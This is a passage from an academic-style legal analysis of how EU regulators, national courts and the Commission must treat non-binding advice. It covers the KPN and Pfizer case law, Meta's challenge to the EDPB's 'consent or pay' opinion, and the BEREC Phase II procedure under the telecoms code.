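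Van Dam describes the *KPN* rule as a duty to comply or explain, and warns that regulators may start to follow the Commission's model automatically because departing from it takes much more explanation. Powers that the legislation gives to national regulators would then pass to the Commission in practice. Cuyvers and van Dam add that the EU may act only where the Treaties give it power, and that an institution evades this limit if its "non-binding" guidance gains binding effect. They think the problem is smaller under a duty to take utmost account, because the EU legislators attached legal effect to the guidance. That seems right for the duty to give reasons, but the duty to follow the guidance as a rule goes further, and the legislators did not write it into the directive.

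### Whether the rule covers advisory bodies

*KPN* concerned a Commission recommendation. Regulators must also take "utmost account" of BEREC's opinions, but the Court of Justice does not appear to have decided whether they must, as a rule, follow those opinions. The answer depends on which part of the Court's reasoning in *KPN* was decisive.

If the wording mattered most, the rule should carry over, because the Court moved directly from "utmost account" to the duty to follow, and legislators who reuse a phrase generally want the same result. There is also a precedent in which the adviser was a committee, not the Commission. In *Friesland Coberco Dairy Foods BV* (2006), Dutch customs had refused a company permission to process goods under customs control. The customs rules required national authorities to take the conclusions of the Customs Code Committee into account, a weaker phrase than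 "utmost account". The Court held that the conclusions were not binding but, as van Dam reports, that the authorities could depart from them only if they gave reasons.

If the purpose of the recommendation mattered most, *KPN* is harder to extend. The Commission had adopted its recommendation because regulators were setting very different charges, and the Advocate General feared that a court-ordered departure from it would widen those differences. Van Dam concluded that the rule does not automatically apply to other guidance. Van Dam also points to a 2017 immigration case in which another Advocate General cited the *KPN* judgment only for the general duty to consider recommendations and left out the stricter part. By 2021, Cuyvers and van Dam were stating the rule for all Commission guidance to which EU legislation gives some legal effect. They did not discuss opinions from bodies like BEREC.

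The test also applies differently to opinions than to recommendations. The Commission's recommendation applied to 28 countries, so a regulator could object that it did not fit its own market. A BEREC opinion deals with one regulator's draft for one market, and BEREC has usually looked at the local facts already. To depart from the opinion, the regulator cannot just cite local conditions in general terms, but has to show that BEREC misread them, missed something or gave them the wrong weight.

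A court would therefore probably require a regulator to answer a BEREC opinion with specific reasons. The court is much less certain to presume that the opinion is right, and even less so if the opinion is addressed to the Commission. The wording argument still applies to those opinions, but the uniformity argument does not, since only one authority is deciding. The Commission must give reasons for its legal acts anyway, under Article 296 of the Treaty.

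### National courts may depart too

Judges' duty to consider recommendations goes back to *Grimaldi* (1989), in which a worker relied on Commission recommendations from the 1960s to argue that Belgium should recognise his hand condition as an occupational disease. The Court of Justice held that recommendations cannot give individuals rights that a court must enforce. But national courts are "bound to take the recommendation into consideration", especially when it helps to interpret national law that implements it or when it is meant to supplement binding EU rules.

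Lawyers generally read *Grimaldi* as a duty to use the recommendation as an aid to interpretation, but not to reach the same result. *KPN* added the stricter test for termination charges. How far *Grimaldi* extends beyond recommendations is uncertain. Cuyvers and van Dam note that the Court applied it by analogy to guidelines on EU structural funds in *Baltlanta* (2014), but in *Kreussler* (2012) said only that national courts "may" take account of a guidance document on medicines. In *BT v Balgarska Narodna Banka* (2021), the Court applied it to a recommendation from the European Banking Authority, an EU agency. That decision brings the status of advisory bodies' texts closer to that of the Commission's, at least for the duty to consider them.

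An objection is that *Grimaldi* asks very little, since a judge can consider a recommendation in one sentence and move on. National telecoms rulings before *KPN* show how widely courts differed:

- **Austria, 2007.** The Supreme Administrative Court annulled a decision because the regulator had not adequately justified acting against the Commission's comments.
- **Belgium.** The Brussels Court of Appeal faulted a regulator for the opposite mistake. It had treated the Commission's view as binding, although the telecoms rules left the choice of obligations to the regulator.
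- **Italy, 2012.** The Council of State upheld a departure that a lower court had annulled.
- **Bulgaria, 2016.** The Supreme Administrative Court struck down an obligation that the Commission had accepted.

In both the Austrian and Belgian cases, the regulator had failed to do its own reasoning, in the first when it rejected advice and in the second when it accepted it. Dutch judges have made the same point as the Belgian ruling in cases outside telecoms. Cuyvers and van Dam describe a series of cases in which the Dutch farm payments agency refused aid for land with more than fifty trees because Commission guidance said so. The Tribunal held that the agency could not apply the guidance strictly, even though a Dutch ministerial regulation had adopted it, because the underlying EU regulation required the agency to consider each farmer's circumstances.

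Italy's regulator let smaller fixed operators charge almost twice as much as Telecom Italia for delivering calls in 2010 and 2011. The Commission criticised the plan in 2010 and urged the regulator in 2011 to set equal charges as soon as possible. The regulator went ahead, and Telecom Italia sued. The regional court in Rome annulled the decisions because the regulator had not rigorously justified them. In particular, it had not shown that the smaller operators faced different costs or lacked economies of scale.

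The Council of State reversed this on two grounds. First, it reasoned that recommendations do not bind, so judges need not set aside decisions that depart from them. Second, it accepted the regulator's technical reasons and noted that the recommendation gave regulators until 2012 to equalise charges. After *KPN*, the first ground is too broad, since a court now has to ask why the regulator departed from the recommendation. The second could still succeed, though it is weakened because the Commission, which wrote the recommendation, had told the regulator that its plan was contrary to it.

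Bulgaria's regulator required the former monopoly to offer competitors virtual access to its local lines. The Commission approved and asked only for all necessary safeguards. In May 2016 a Bulgarian court annulled this requirement as disproportionate. It read a 2014 Commission recommendation as calling for less regulation over time, and it did not engage with the Commission's letter on the case. Four months later, in *KPN*, the Court of Justice confirmed that national courts may review proportionality, but held that they need reasons drawn from the facts of the case to depart from a recommendation. The Bulgarian court had argued mostly from the recommendation's general aims.

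In most cases, courts' freedom to depart from guidelines probably matters less than these disputes suggest. Cuyvers and van Dam report that Dutch courts generally apply Commission guidelines without explaining why or questioning their validity. In the three policy areas that van Dam studied, no Dutch court had asked the Court of Justice about a guideline's meaning or validity.

### Scientific advice

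The EU courts apply a stricter standard when an institution rejects scientific advice. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers used virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to make animals grow faster. Denmark banned this use in 1998 because it feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council nevertheless withdrew the EU authorisation in December 1998, and Pfizer, the only producer, sued.

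In Pfizer's case against the Council, the General Court (then the Court of First Instance) held that the scientific committee's opinion did not bind the EU institutions. If they disregarded it, however, they had to explain why, addressing the committee's findings point by point, and their reasons had to be at least as scientifically rigorous as the opinion. They could rely on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence of comparable weight. If they rejected only part of the opinion, they could also use the parts they accepted. The court ruled against Pfizer. The Council had accepted much of the committee's analysis of how resistance develops but drawn a different conclusion, and it had also relied on reports from international, EU and national bodies.

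Under this standard, the institutions still decide how much risk society should accept, because that is a political choice. The Court reasoned that experts have scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate, and so cannot exercise public authority. An institution needs scientific evidence to dispute the scientists' estimate of a risk, but not to decide that the estimated risk is too high. In practice the estimate and the decision are hard to separate, because an opinion of "no immediate risk" contains both an estimate and a judgement about which risks are worth acting on.

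An institution could try to avoid the standard by not consulting the scientists. In *Alpharma*, a parallel case about another antibiotic in the same ban, the Council had acted without the committee's opinion on that substance. The General Court held that an institution may do this only in exceptional circumstances, where other sources guarantee scientific objectivity, and found that the Council had met this condition.

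A court can annul an authority's decision even when it follows scientific advice. *Artegodan v Commission*, decided a few weeks after *Pfizer*, concerned slimming drugs related to amphetamine. The Commission had let them stay on the market in 1996, but in 2000 it ordered member states to withdraw them because the EU's medicines committee had changed its mind about whether they worked. The General Court annulled the orders. It found that the Commission had no power to issue them, and also that the committee had no new data on the drugs and had only adopted a stricter way of assessing them.

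The General Court explained that judges can review such an opinion without acting as scientists, by checking whether the committee worked properly, whether its opinion is consistent and gives reasons, and whether there is an understandable link between the medical findings and the conclusion. If the committee departs from the main expert reports before it, it must explain why. A decision that relies on an opinion with any of these defects is itself defective. The Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2003 on the question of power alone and did not rule on the rest.

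Under the general rule behind both cases, EU judges do not replace an authority's assessment of complex technical or scientific facts with their own. They look for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice made this review more demanding by requiring judges to check also that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and can support the conclusion.

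Procedure matters more when the courts' review is limited. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty. The Commission refused because its expert group believed that a European firm made an equivalent instrument. The Commission admitted that it always followed the group because it had no other source of information. But no one in the group knew enough about the fields in which the university would use the microscope. The Court of Justice declared the decision invalid. It held that an authority with wide discretion must examine all relevant aspects carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. An authority does not meet the duty of careful examination by following advice from people without the necessary expertise.

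### Adequate and inadequate reasons

Article 296, as reproduced in the case-law database BAILII, requires every EU legal act to state its reasons and to refer to any opinions "required by the Treaties". Read literally, the duty to refer to opinions does not cover those required only by a regulation or directive, which include almost all the advice of BEREC, the EDPB and ESMA. The authority must still give reasons, however, and these must address any opinion it had to consider. Article 296 does not apply to national regulators, but sectoral legislation, national law and the right to an effective remedy lead to much the same result.

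An authority's reasons do not have to be exhaustive. In a passage reproduced by Lexxion, a legal publisher, the General Court accepted that an institution need not address matters "plainly of secondary importance" or anticipate every objection, and that the time available for the decision is relevant. Clear but mistaken reasons still satisfy the duty to give reasons, and the claimant must challenge the mistake separately.

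In 2015 the European Commission criticised the analysis by the Dutch regulator, ACM, of access to KPN's copper and fibre networks. In its letter, the Commission noted that it had earlier urged ACM's predecessor to better explain why it treated fibre to homes and fibre to offices differently. According to ACM's *Highest court in the Netherlands confirms*, the regulator then added to its justification, kept the obligation on KPN to admit competitors, and won in the Tribunal. ACM disagreed with the Commission on the outcome but used the criticism to improve its reasoning before the decision took effect.

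The fibre price cap can serve as a worked example. Suppose the network costs €7 a month for each home it passes, whether or not the home subscribes. The cost per subscriber is then €7 divided by the share of homes that subscribe. The regulator expects half of them to do so, which gives a cap of €14. BEREC's opinion uses 35 per cent, the average in eight other member states, which gives €20, and warns that the lower cap will discourage investment. The regulator keeps €14 and writes:

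> The authority has taken the utmost account of BEREC's opinion. The opinion is not binding, and the authority considers its own model better suited to national conditions. It therefore maintains the cap of €14.

These reasons would probably fail. The first sentence asserts that the regulator met its duty but gives a court nothing to check. The second is true of every BEREC opinion and every country. Nobody could tell from the text what BEREC had objected to, and the operator could not work out which assumption to attack. A better version would read:

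> BEREC considers that 35 per cent of homes will subscribe, as in eight other member states, and that the cap is therefore too low. The authority does not use this figure because 52 per cent of homes subscribe where the operator has sold fibre for more than four years. The operator will also close its copper network in 2028, and none of the eight states has set such a date. The authority examined a cap of €20 and found that competitors could not then match the operator's retail prices. It accepts that investment could suffer if demand grows more slowly than expected, and will recalculate the cap in two years if fewer than 45 per cent of homes subscribe.

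This version states BEREC's point fairly and answers it with facts about this market, as *KPN* requires for a recommendation. It considers the alternative and adopts part of BEREC's concern. A court might still find the 52 per cent figure unreliable, perhaps because the operator built first in wealthy districts, but it could test a specific claim. If BEREC had already discussed the copper closure and thought it unimportant, the regulator would have to answer that too.

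If the dispute were about health and a scientific committee had found the network's equipment safe, *Pfizer* would require an EU institution that wanted to ban it as unsafe to have a second opinion or studies of similar quality that contradicted the committee's findings. The institution would also have to set out this evidence in the decision itself, because the EU courts do not normally let an institution give its reasons for the first time in court.

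## Whether advice can itself be challenged in court

EU law normally does not let a company challenge advice directly in court. A company can ask the EU courts to annul only a challengeable act, meaning one intended to have binding legal effects. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union excludes the institutions' recommendations and opinions. It covers acts of bodies and agencies, such as BEREC and the EDPB, only if these are intended to produce legal effects for third parties. Suppose the operator's competitors, who want the low fibre price cap, think that BEREC's opinion against it rests on a mistake. Attacking the opinion at once would save time, but they would normally have to wait to see what the regulator does with it.

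To decide whether a document can be challenged, the courts look at its content, the context in which the body adopted it and the body's powers, rather than its title. An "opinion" that contained orders would therefore be challengeable. A company must also have standing to sue. Unless the act is addressed to it, it must usually show that the act concerns it directly and individually. It has about two months to sue.

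The leading case on recommendations is *Belgium v Commission* (2018). In 2014 the Commission had recommended how member states should protect people who gamble online. Belgium challenged this as a disguised attempt to harmonise gambling law. As a member state it did not have to prove standing, so the only obstacle was the nature of the document. The Court of Justice held the action inadmissible, because the Treaty gives the institutions a power "to exhort and to persuade" that is distinct from the power to bind. The Court left one exception, for a text whose content shows that it is not a genuine recommendation.

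### Meta and the "consent or pay" opinion

Since November 2023 Meta had offered European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between consenting to advertising based on their personal data and paying a fee. The data protection authorities of Norway, the Netherlands and Hamburg asked the EDPB when such a choice produces valid consent. In Opinion 8/2024, adopted on 17 April 2024, the EDPB answered that in most cases large platforms would not obtain valid consent if they offered only those two options. It advised them to consider also offering a free version with less intrusive advertising, such as ads matched to topics the user has selected. It added that the fee must not be so high that it stops people from refusing consent, and that national authorities must assess each case separately.

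Meta sued the EDPB in June 2024, asking for annulment and compensation. *Action brought on 27 June 2024* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) lists seven arguments, including that the EDPB had invented an obligation, had not acted impartially and had not heard Meta. Meta also argued that Article 64(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets the EDPB give opinions on general questions, is contrary to *Meroni* and *Romano*. The Council's lawyers decided to seek to intervene in defence of that provision (Council of the European Union, *Case before the General Court of the European Union*, 2024).

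The General Court did not rule on any of this. The EDPB objected that its opinion was not a challengeable act, and the court agreed on the basis of the written submissions, in the order published as the EU General Court's *Ordonnance du Tribunal* (2025) on 29 April 2025. Meta had argued that the opinion bound in practice, whatever its form, and the court answered each of its main points:

- **The threat of a binding decision.** Meta said that the EDPB could force national authorities to follow the opinion by adopting a binding decision. The court replied that only the later decision would bind, and that the EDPB might revise its general guidance once it examined a real case.
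- **The wording.** Meta said that the drafting left authorities and platforms almost no room for judgement. The court read phrases such as "should" and "in most cases" in the light of the whole text, and found a framework for assessing these models that did not condemn them across the board.
- **The Irish regulator.** The Irish Data Protection Commission, which leads on cases about Meta, had told the company that it considered itself obliged to take the opinion into account. The court held that the regulators' duty to cooperate cannot make a non-binding text binding, even if they must consider it.
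- **The procedure.** The EDPB relied on the VodafoneZiggo case, in which the EU courts had refused to review the Commission's comments on a Dutch telecoms plan. Meta answered that those comments belonged to a consultation, while the EDPB's opinion belonged to a mechanism for enforcing consistency. The court found that this mechanism also has a consultative phase, which comes before any binding decision.

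Meta also pointed to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which apply the data protection rules but are outside the EU. Their courts cannot ask the Court of Justice whether an EDPB opinion is valid, so Meta feared conflicting rulings. The General Court accepted that this could happen but said the risk came from the agreement that extends EU rules to those countries. It noted that their courts can consult the EFTA Court, which serves the three countries.

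The most important passage for advisory bodies concerns the duty to take "utmost account" of an opinion. The EDPB argued in its defence that national authorities need only take utmost account of its opinion. The court held that they do not have even that duty for opinions on general questions. The duty applies to opinions under Article 64(1), which concern a particular authority's draft decision and can lead to a binding ruling if the authority rejects them. No such regime exists for general opinions, so "no special authority is attached" to them, in the words of the Court of Justice of the European Union's English summary of the order.

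Article 65(1)(c) of the regulation allows a binding decision when an authority does not follow an opinion issued "under Article 64", without distinguishing the two types of opinion. An authority may therefore risk a binding ruling for rejecting a general opinion even if it has no express duty to take utmost account of it. The General Court mentioned the provision but said only that the opinion itself remained non-binding. Meta's argument about the threat therefore described the pressure on the Irish regulator better than it described the regulator's obligations.

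Meta's claim for compensation also failed. Meta expected many users to choose a free version, which would reduce its income from advertising and subscriptions. The court found this loss uncertain because it depended on later decisions by the Irish regulator or the EDPB, and added that any loss would result from those decisions or from Meta's own conduct. On this reasoning, a company that changes its product to comply with an opinion can rarely recover the cost from the body that wrote it, because the change counts as voluntary.

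Meta appealed on 10 July 2025 (Case C-454/25 P), according to LexisNexis' *Meta appeals to CJEU against General Court order* (2025). Meta accuses the General Court of "contradictory and insufficient reasoning", as MLex reported in *Meta’s appeal over ‘consent or pay’ rejection published by top EU Court* (2025). The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled yet.

### WhatsApp and the binding decision

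While that appeal was pending, the Court of Justice decided a case about the EDPB's other main instrument, the binding decision. The Irish regulator had investigated whether WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, told people clearly enough how it used their data. In December 2020 it sent a draft decision to the other national authorities, which did not agree on parts of it. The EDPB settled the dispute in Binding Decision 1/2021, which found infringements and required the Irish regulator to change its planned measures, including the fines. The regulator then fined WhatsApp €225 million.

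WhatsApp challenged the fine in the Irish courts and the EDPB's decision in the General Court. In December 2022 the General Court rejected the second action because the EDPB's decision was only an intermediate step and WhatsApp could challenge the Irish decision in the Irish courts. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice set that order aside (Court of Justice of the European Union, *GDPR*, 2026). The Court held that the EDPB's decision bound the national authorities and was the EDPB's final position on every issue referred to it. The decision was also of direct concern to WhatsApp, because the Irish regulator had no discretion over the result. The case went back to the General Court, which must now rule on whether the EDPB was right.

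The EDPB issued both documents to guide or instruct national authorities, and either could affect the company only through the Irish regulator. Only the opinion was advice, because it left the regulator legally free to reach a different result. After the opinion, the regulator could still have accepted Meta's model, at the risk of a later ruling against it, but after the binding decision it could not have dropped the infringements that the EDPB had found.

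The judgment also exposes a weakness in the Meta order. According to De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges*, the Court of Justice criticised the General Court for conflating the tests for challengeability and standing. Whether an act is challengeable depends on whether it binds anyone outside the body that adopted it. Its effect on the claimant matters only for standing. In the Meta case, the General Court had again started by asking whether the act changed the claimant's own legal position. Meta can use this on appeal, but it will probably not change the outcome, because the General Court found that the opinion bound no third party before turning to Meta.

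The law firm DAC Beachcroft reads the judgment more broadly and suggests that companies may now also be able to challenge the EDPB's non-binding opinions under Article 64. That is hard to reconcile with the Court's reasoning, which depends on the national authorities having no choice. The strongest candidate for a challenge would be an opinion under Article 64(1), because the national authority must take utmost account of it, but even then the authority can refuse to follow it. De Bandt considers it an open question whether the judgment applies beyond dispute-settling decisions.

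### The indirect route through a national court

Competitors who cannot challenge BEREC's opinion directly can still have it reviewed. If the regulator follows the opinion and raises the fibre price cap from €14 to €20, they can challenge that decision in a national court and argue that the opinion was unlawful. Under Article 267 of the Treaty, the national court can then ask the Court of Justice whether the opinion is valid. The article covers all acts of EU institutions and bodies and does not exclude opinions. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Belgium v Commission* that it can review non-binding acts in this way, and the General Court pointed to the same route in the Meta order.

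The fullest example is *FBF* (2021). The European Banking Authority, ESMA's counterpart for banks, had issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell retail products. The French supervisor announced in a notice that it would comply, and the French banking federation (FBF) challenged the notice in France's highest administrative court. The Court of Justice held that the guidelines were not binding and that nobody could bring a direct action against them, but it still examined their validity at the French court's request. It checked strictly whether the agency had stayed within the powers legislators gave it, and concluded that it had.

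*FBF* shows that the indirect route is available earlier, and to more claimants, than it first appears. French law allowed the federation to challenge the notice without waiting for the supervisor to punish a bank. The Court also held that EU law does not require claimants in national courts to meet the strict standing conditions that apply in Luxembourg. How early a company can act therefore depends on national law, and a company in a country where courts review only individual decisions has to wait longer than a French one.

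In *BT v Balgarska Narodna Banka* (2021), the Court of Justice declared a European Banking Authority recommendation partly invalid. Bulgaria's central bank had placed a failing bank under special supervision in June 2014 and suspended its payments, and depositors could not get at their money for months. In October the Authority found that the central bank was breaching EU rules on deposit guarantees and sent it the recommendation. A depositor relied on the recommendation in a claim for damages. The Bulgarian court had to consider it, as *Grimaldi* requires, but the Court of Justice held that the Authority had wrongly treated the decision to impose supervision as a formal finding that deposits were unavailable, which was a separate step under the directive.

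A national judge who thinks an opinion is wrong does not always need a preliminary ruling from the Court of Justice. National courts cannot annul EU acts, but they can decline to follow non-binding ones, within the limits that *KPN* set for recommendations. A reference is most useful where the judge would otherwise have to defer to the opinion or where several countries apply the same text. When the Commission makes the final decision, the route is shorter. A company with standing can challenge that decision in the General Court and contest the advice behind it in the same case, as the drug makers did in *Artegodan*.

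The indirect route also has no separate deadline for attacking the advice, whereas missing the deadline for a binding act can prevent a later challenge. Taylor Wessing (2025) warns that a company that could have sued directly over an EDPB decision, but missed the deadline, may be unable to question that decision later in a national court. The Court of Justice applies this bar only to those who clearly could have sued directly. After the WhatsApp judgment, companies in WhatsApp's position would be unwise to wait. In *Court of Justice of the European Union Confirms Judicial Review* (2026), Wilson Sonsini expects them to sue both the EDPB in Luxembourg and the national regulator at home. If the national case depends on the EDPB decision, the national court must pause it or refer a question to the Court of Justice, according to PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon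 against privacy watchdogs*. A company that objects to an opinion has only the indirect route, but can use it whenever an authority applies the opinion.

### Does soft law escape review?

In *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz calls the EDPB's guidance "quasi-legislation without accountability". He argues that national authorities often treat the guidance as mandatory and businesses adapt to it, while its non-binding label keeps it out of the EU courts. He welcomes the prospect of direct review for binding decisions but expects any indirect review of opinions to be "too little, too late".

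According to the General Court, an opinion can affect a company directly only if an authority or court adopts its content in a decision, which the company can then challenge. This is correct about legal obligation, but it assumes that someone will take a decision. A platform that reads the EDPB's opinion has to choose between changing its business model and risking a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. If it changes the model, no authority takes a decision and no court reviews the opinion, so the platform can get a ruling only by risking the fine. Delay also supports the critics, since the Court of Justice ruled on the Bulgarian recommendation more than six years after the agency issued it.

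Direct review, however, would address only the first of Barczentewicz's two complaints, that nobody can test the EDPB's opinions in court quickly. The second is that the EDPB gives privacy too much weight against other rights, and a court might not accept that argument. If the General Court had examined Opinion 8/2024 and upheld it, Meta would have been in a worse position than it is now. This happened to the French banks in *FBF*, where their challenge ended with a judgment that the guidelines were valid.

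Advocate General Michal Bobek had proposed a middle course in *Belgium v Commission*. He argued that the test of binding effects dated from a time when soft law was rarer and simpler, and that recommendations could now have legal effects without being binding. In his view, courts should ask whether a recommendation's text, context and purpose would lead a reasonable addressee to conclude that a change in its behaviour was expected. Precise wording, reporting duties and pressure from other authorities would all support that conclusion. Meta would have had a much better case on this test, given what the Irish regulator had told it.

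The Court of Justice did not adopt the proposal, and there are sensible reasons for caution. Much advice is meant to change behaviour, so the proposed test could open a large share of it to direct actions by member states, and by any company that could prove standing. Advisory bodies might respond by writing vaguer opinions, which would be less useful to anyone trying to learn how a rule applies. Direct review would also start a time limit for bringing a challenge for anyone who clearly had standing. The remaining objection to the Court's position is strongest for member states, because a government that ignores a recommendation adopts no measure that anyone could contest, and so may never get a court to examine whether the Commission should have issued the recommendation.

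### What immunity does to the weight of advice

An opinion's immunity from direct challenge lowers its legal weight. To win the Meta case, the EDPB had to argue that its opinion had no legal effect on the company, and the court went further by denying that a duty of utmost account applied to the opinion. A regulator that wants to depart from a general EDPB opinion can now quote that order. Companies can also question an opinion in any later case that depends on it, whereas a binding decision is largely safe from those who could have challenged it once the deadline for doing so has passed.

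The lack of court review probably increases an opinion's practical influence, at least for a few years. No EU court has examined whether Opinion 8/2024 is right since it was issued in April 2024, and authorities and platforms have had to plan around it. The WhatsApp judgment may strengthen this effect. WhatsApp told The Irish Times (*WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine*, 2026) that the EDPB could now be "held fully accountable by the EU courts", but the judgment applies only to binding decisions. Opinions are therefore now the less risky instrument for a body that wants to avoid litigation. The EDPB cannot always choose between the two, since it can issue binding decisions only in defined cases, but authorities can ask it for a general opinion before any dispute arises.

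This immunity depends on how the body words its advice. The General Court relied on the EDPB's repeated statements that authorities must decide case by case and on the range of free alternatives it described. If the EDPB had declared every two-option model unlawful and told authorities to prohibit them, Meta could have argued much more convincingly that this was not a genuine opinion. An advisory body that wants to avoid challenges in the EU courts therefore has to leave the authority some room to disagree, which a reluctant regulator will use.

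## Telecoms: advice backed by a Commission veto

A telecoms regulator that disagrees with BEREC may also have to deal with the Commission, which sees the regulator's important drafts before adoption and can block some of them. Articles 32 and 33 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018), known as the European Electronic Communications Code, set out the procedure. BEREC gives its opinion after the Commission has objected to a draft and before the Commission decides whether to insist. For most drafts the Commission must consider the opinion but can act against it, though for a few it can use its veto only if BEREC agrees.

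### From draft to decision

Regulators intervene in a telecoms market in three stages. They define the market, such as wholesale access to local fibre lines. They decide whether any operator has significant market power, a position equivalent to dominance that lets it act largely independently of competitors and customers. If one does, they impose remedies on it, such as a duty to give competitors access to its network at a capped price.

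The fibre price cap in the earlier example is a remedy, so Article 33 applies. Suppose the regulator publishes its draft on 1 March, with reasons, and sends it to the Commission, BEREC and the other national regulators:

1. They may all comment until 1 April. If the Commission does no more than comment, the regulator may adopt the cap, taking utmost account of the comments.
2. The Commission may instead declare, by the same date, that it has "serious doubts" whether the cap complies with EU law, or that the cap would create a barrier to the internal market. This opens an in-depth review, called Phase II, and the regulator may not adopt the cap for another three months.
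3. BEREC has six weeks, until 13 May, to publish a reasoned opinion on whether the regulator should amend or withdraw the draft.
4. Until 1 July the regulator, BEREC and the Commission look for a better measure together. The regulator can amend the draft, withdraw it or keep it.
5. By 1 August the Commission either lifts its reservations or recommends that the regulator amend or withdraw the draft.
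6. Within a month of that step the regulator sends the Commission and BEREC its final measure. If it keeps the draft against a recommendation, it must give reasons.

Article 32 sets a shorter timetable for drafts that define a market or decide who has market power. The Commission's objection suspends the draft for two months, and within that time the Commission must either veto the draft or lift its reservations. BEREC has no separate deadline, so it must finish its opinion in time for the Commission to read it before deciding.

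A Swedish case shows how quickly the procedure moves. According to BEREC (2025), the Commission registered two drafts on call termination on 18 November 2024, sent the Swedish regulator questions on 25 and 29 November, and opened Phase II on 18 December. On 24 December, BEREC set up a working group to decide whether the Commission's doubts were justified.

A regulator that cannot wait may adopt provisional measures first and consult later, but only in exceptional circumstances. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which reviews how the Code has worked, counts only 11 such measures since 2020, by six regulators.

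### Three levels of Commission power

The Commission could already veto market definitions and findings of market power before BEREC existed. The 2009 reform also let it review remedies, but only to make recommendations on them. The 2018 Code lets it veto two kinds of remedy, but only if BEREC shares its serious doubts.

| What the draft does | If BEREC shares the Commission's doubts | If BEREC does not |
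|---|---|---|
| Defines a market that differs from the Commission's recommended list, or decides whether an operator has significant market power | Commission may veto | Commission may veto |
| Imposes, changes or removes most other obligations | Commission may recommend changes | Commission may recommend changes |
| Accepts certain commitments to share investment in new networks (Article 76(2)), or extends some access obligations beyond the first connection point outside a building (Article 61(3)) | Commission may veto | Commission may only recommend changes |

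The Commission must take utmost account of BEREC's opinion in every row of the table. It must also explain its decisions more fully than under most of the duties described earlier. To veto a draft, it must provide a detailed and objective analysis with specific proposals for amending the draft. When it issues a recommendation, it must give reasons, "in particular where BEREC does not share" its doubts, a rare case of legislators requiring the Commission to explain a disagreement with its adviser.

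In the last row, the Commission can veto only if BEREC agrees, so BEREC's opinion is advice in name only. The two-thirds voting rule makes this a substantial obstacle, because ten of BEREC's 27 members can block agreement. A deadlock has much less effect for ordinary remedies, because the Commission must take account of BEREC's opinion "if any" and can issue its recommendation without one.

The legislators gave BEREC its strongest role in this conditional veto, but few cases have come under it, so the Commission has hardly ever needed to use it. No regulator has formally applied the co-investment rules in Article 76. In Italy an operator tried to use them, but the regulator withdrew its notification when the operator changed its prices, and later rejected the offer. Eight countries have ordered access to wiring inside buildings under Article 61(3), and only four of them allow for connection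 points outside the building.

### How often the Commission objects, and what follows

The European Commission's evaluation of BEREC counts 13 Phase II opinions from 2018 to 2024, with four in 2018, four in 2022 and one in each other year. It calls them timely and valuable but does not report how often the Commission or the regulators followed them.

The Commission appears to number notifications in a single sequence for the whole EU, so the case numbers give a rough total. A Dutch case that it decided in August 2018 is number 2099, and the second Swedish draft of November 2024 is number 2556. That makes about 460 notifications in a little over six years, with fewer than three Phase II opinions for every hundred drafts.

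Better figures on outcomes exist for 2013, when BEREC (2013) summarised all 13 Phase II cases on which it had given an opinion that year, three more than in 2012. The case numbers run from 1392 to 1500, so there were about 12 opinions for every hundred drafts. BEREC itself totalled only its disagreements with the Commission, of which there were four. A count from its case summaries gives the rest:

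| Outcome by mid-December 2013 | BEREC shared the doubts, at least mostly | BEREC did not |
|---|---|---|
| Commission veto | 2 | 0 |
| Commission recommendation | 5 | 1 |
| Regulator withdrew before a Commission decision | 1 | 1 |
| No outcome recorded | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 4 |

BEREC sided with the Commission against one of its own members in nine of the 13 cases, so its board does not simply protect the regulators who sit on it. But BEREC and the Commission agreed less than this figure suggests. In Estonia the Commission objected to a method based on historic costs because it could push access prices too low. BEREC said only that the regulator had not justified the method well enough, and asked it to add evidence. It made a similar request in a Spanish case about broadband prices.

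The Commission reached a formal decision in eight of the cases and went against BEREC in one. That share is low mainly because the two usually agreed. The case in which it went against BEREC was the only disagreement that had reached a Commission decision by December.

Regulators followed BEREC less readily. In six cases about remedies, BEREC found the Commission's doubts wholly or mostly justified. Italy's regulator withdrew its draft. In the other five cases, three of them German, the Commission issued a recommendation. BEREC's summary records no amended drafts, but it ends at the recommendations, so it does not show how many regulators later complied.

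The Commission also has more effect than its formal decisions show. *Article 7a of the EU telecoms Framework Directive*, by the consultancy Analysys Mason, says that the Commission used letters of serious doubt sparingly and that they often made regulators withdraw their proposals before any veto. Ordinary comments seem to have less force. The Commission told the German regulator in 2018 that too much time passed between its market reviews and the resulting remedies, and had to repeat the point in 2020.

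Phase II cases have become rarer partly because regulators no longer choose how to calculate call termination charges. That choice was the subject of the *KPN* litigation and of five of the 13 cases in 2013. The Commission now sets maximum rates for the whole Union in a delegated regulation, and BEREC's *Opinions* lists a 2025 opinion on the regulation's review.

### The German regulator holds out

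In 2013 the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, proposed caps, lasting until November 2014, on what mobile operators could charge for delivering calls. Its method let those charges cover a share of the operators' general costs, which the Commission's 2009 recommendation ruled out. The regulator argued that it could not reliably measure how callers and the people they call respond to prices. It also expected operators that lost this income to raise their own customers' prices.

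The Commission rejected both arguments. It said that the recommended method distributes payments between operators more efficiently, and that callers in other member states would bear the cost of higher German charges. BEREC agreed, finding that the regulator had not proved that national circumstances justified departing from that method. The Court of Justice adopted a similar test three years later in *KPN*.

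The regulator did not change its position, and on 27 June 2013 the Commission recommended that it amend or withdraw the caps. BEREC considered that two further German drafts, on the fixed-line charges of Deutsche Telekom and of its competitors, had the same fault. It advised the regulator to use the recommended method for Deutsche Telekom without a transition period. By late October the Commission had issued three recommendations to Germany on essentially the same point.

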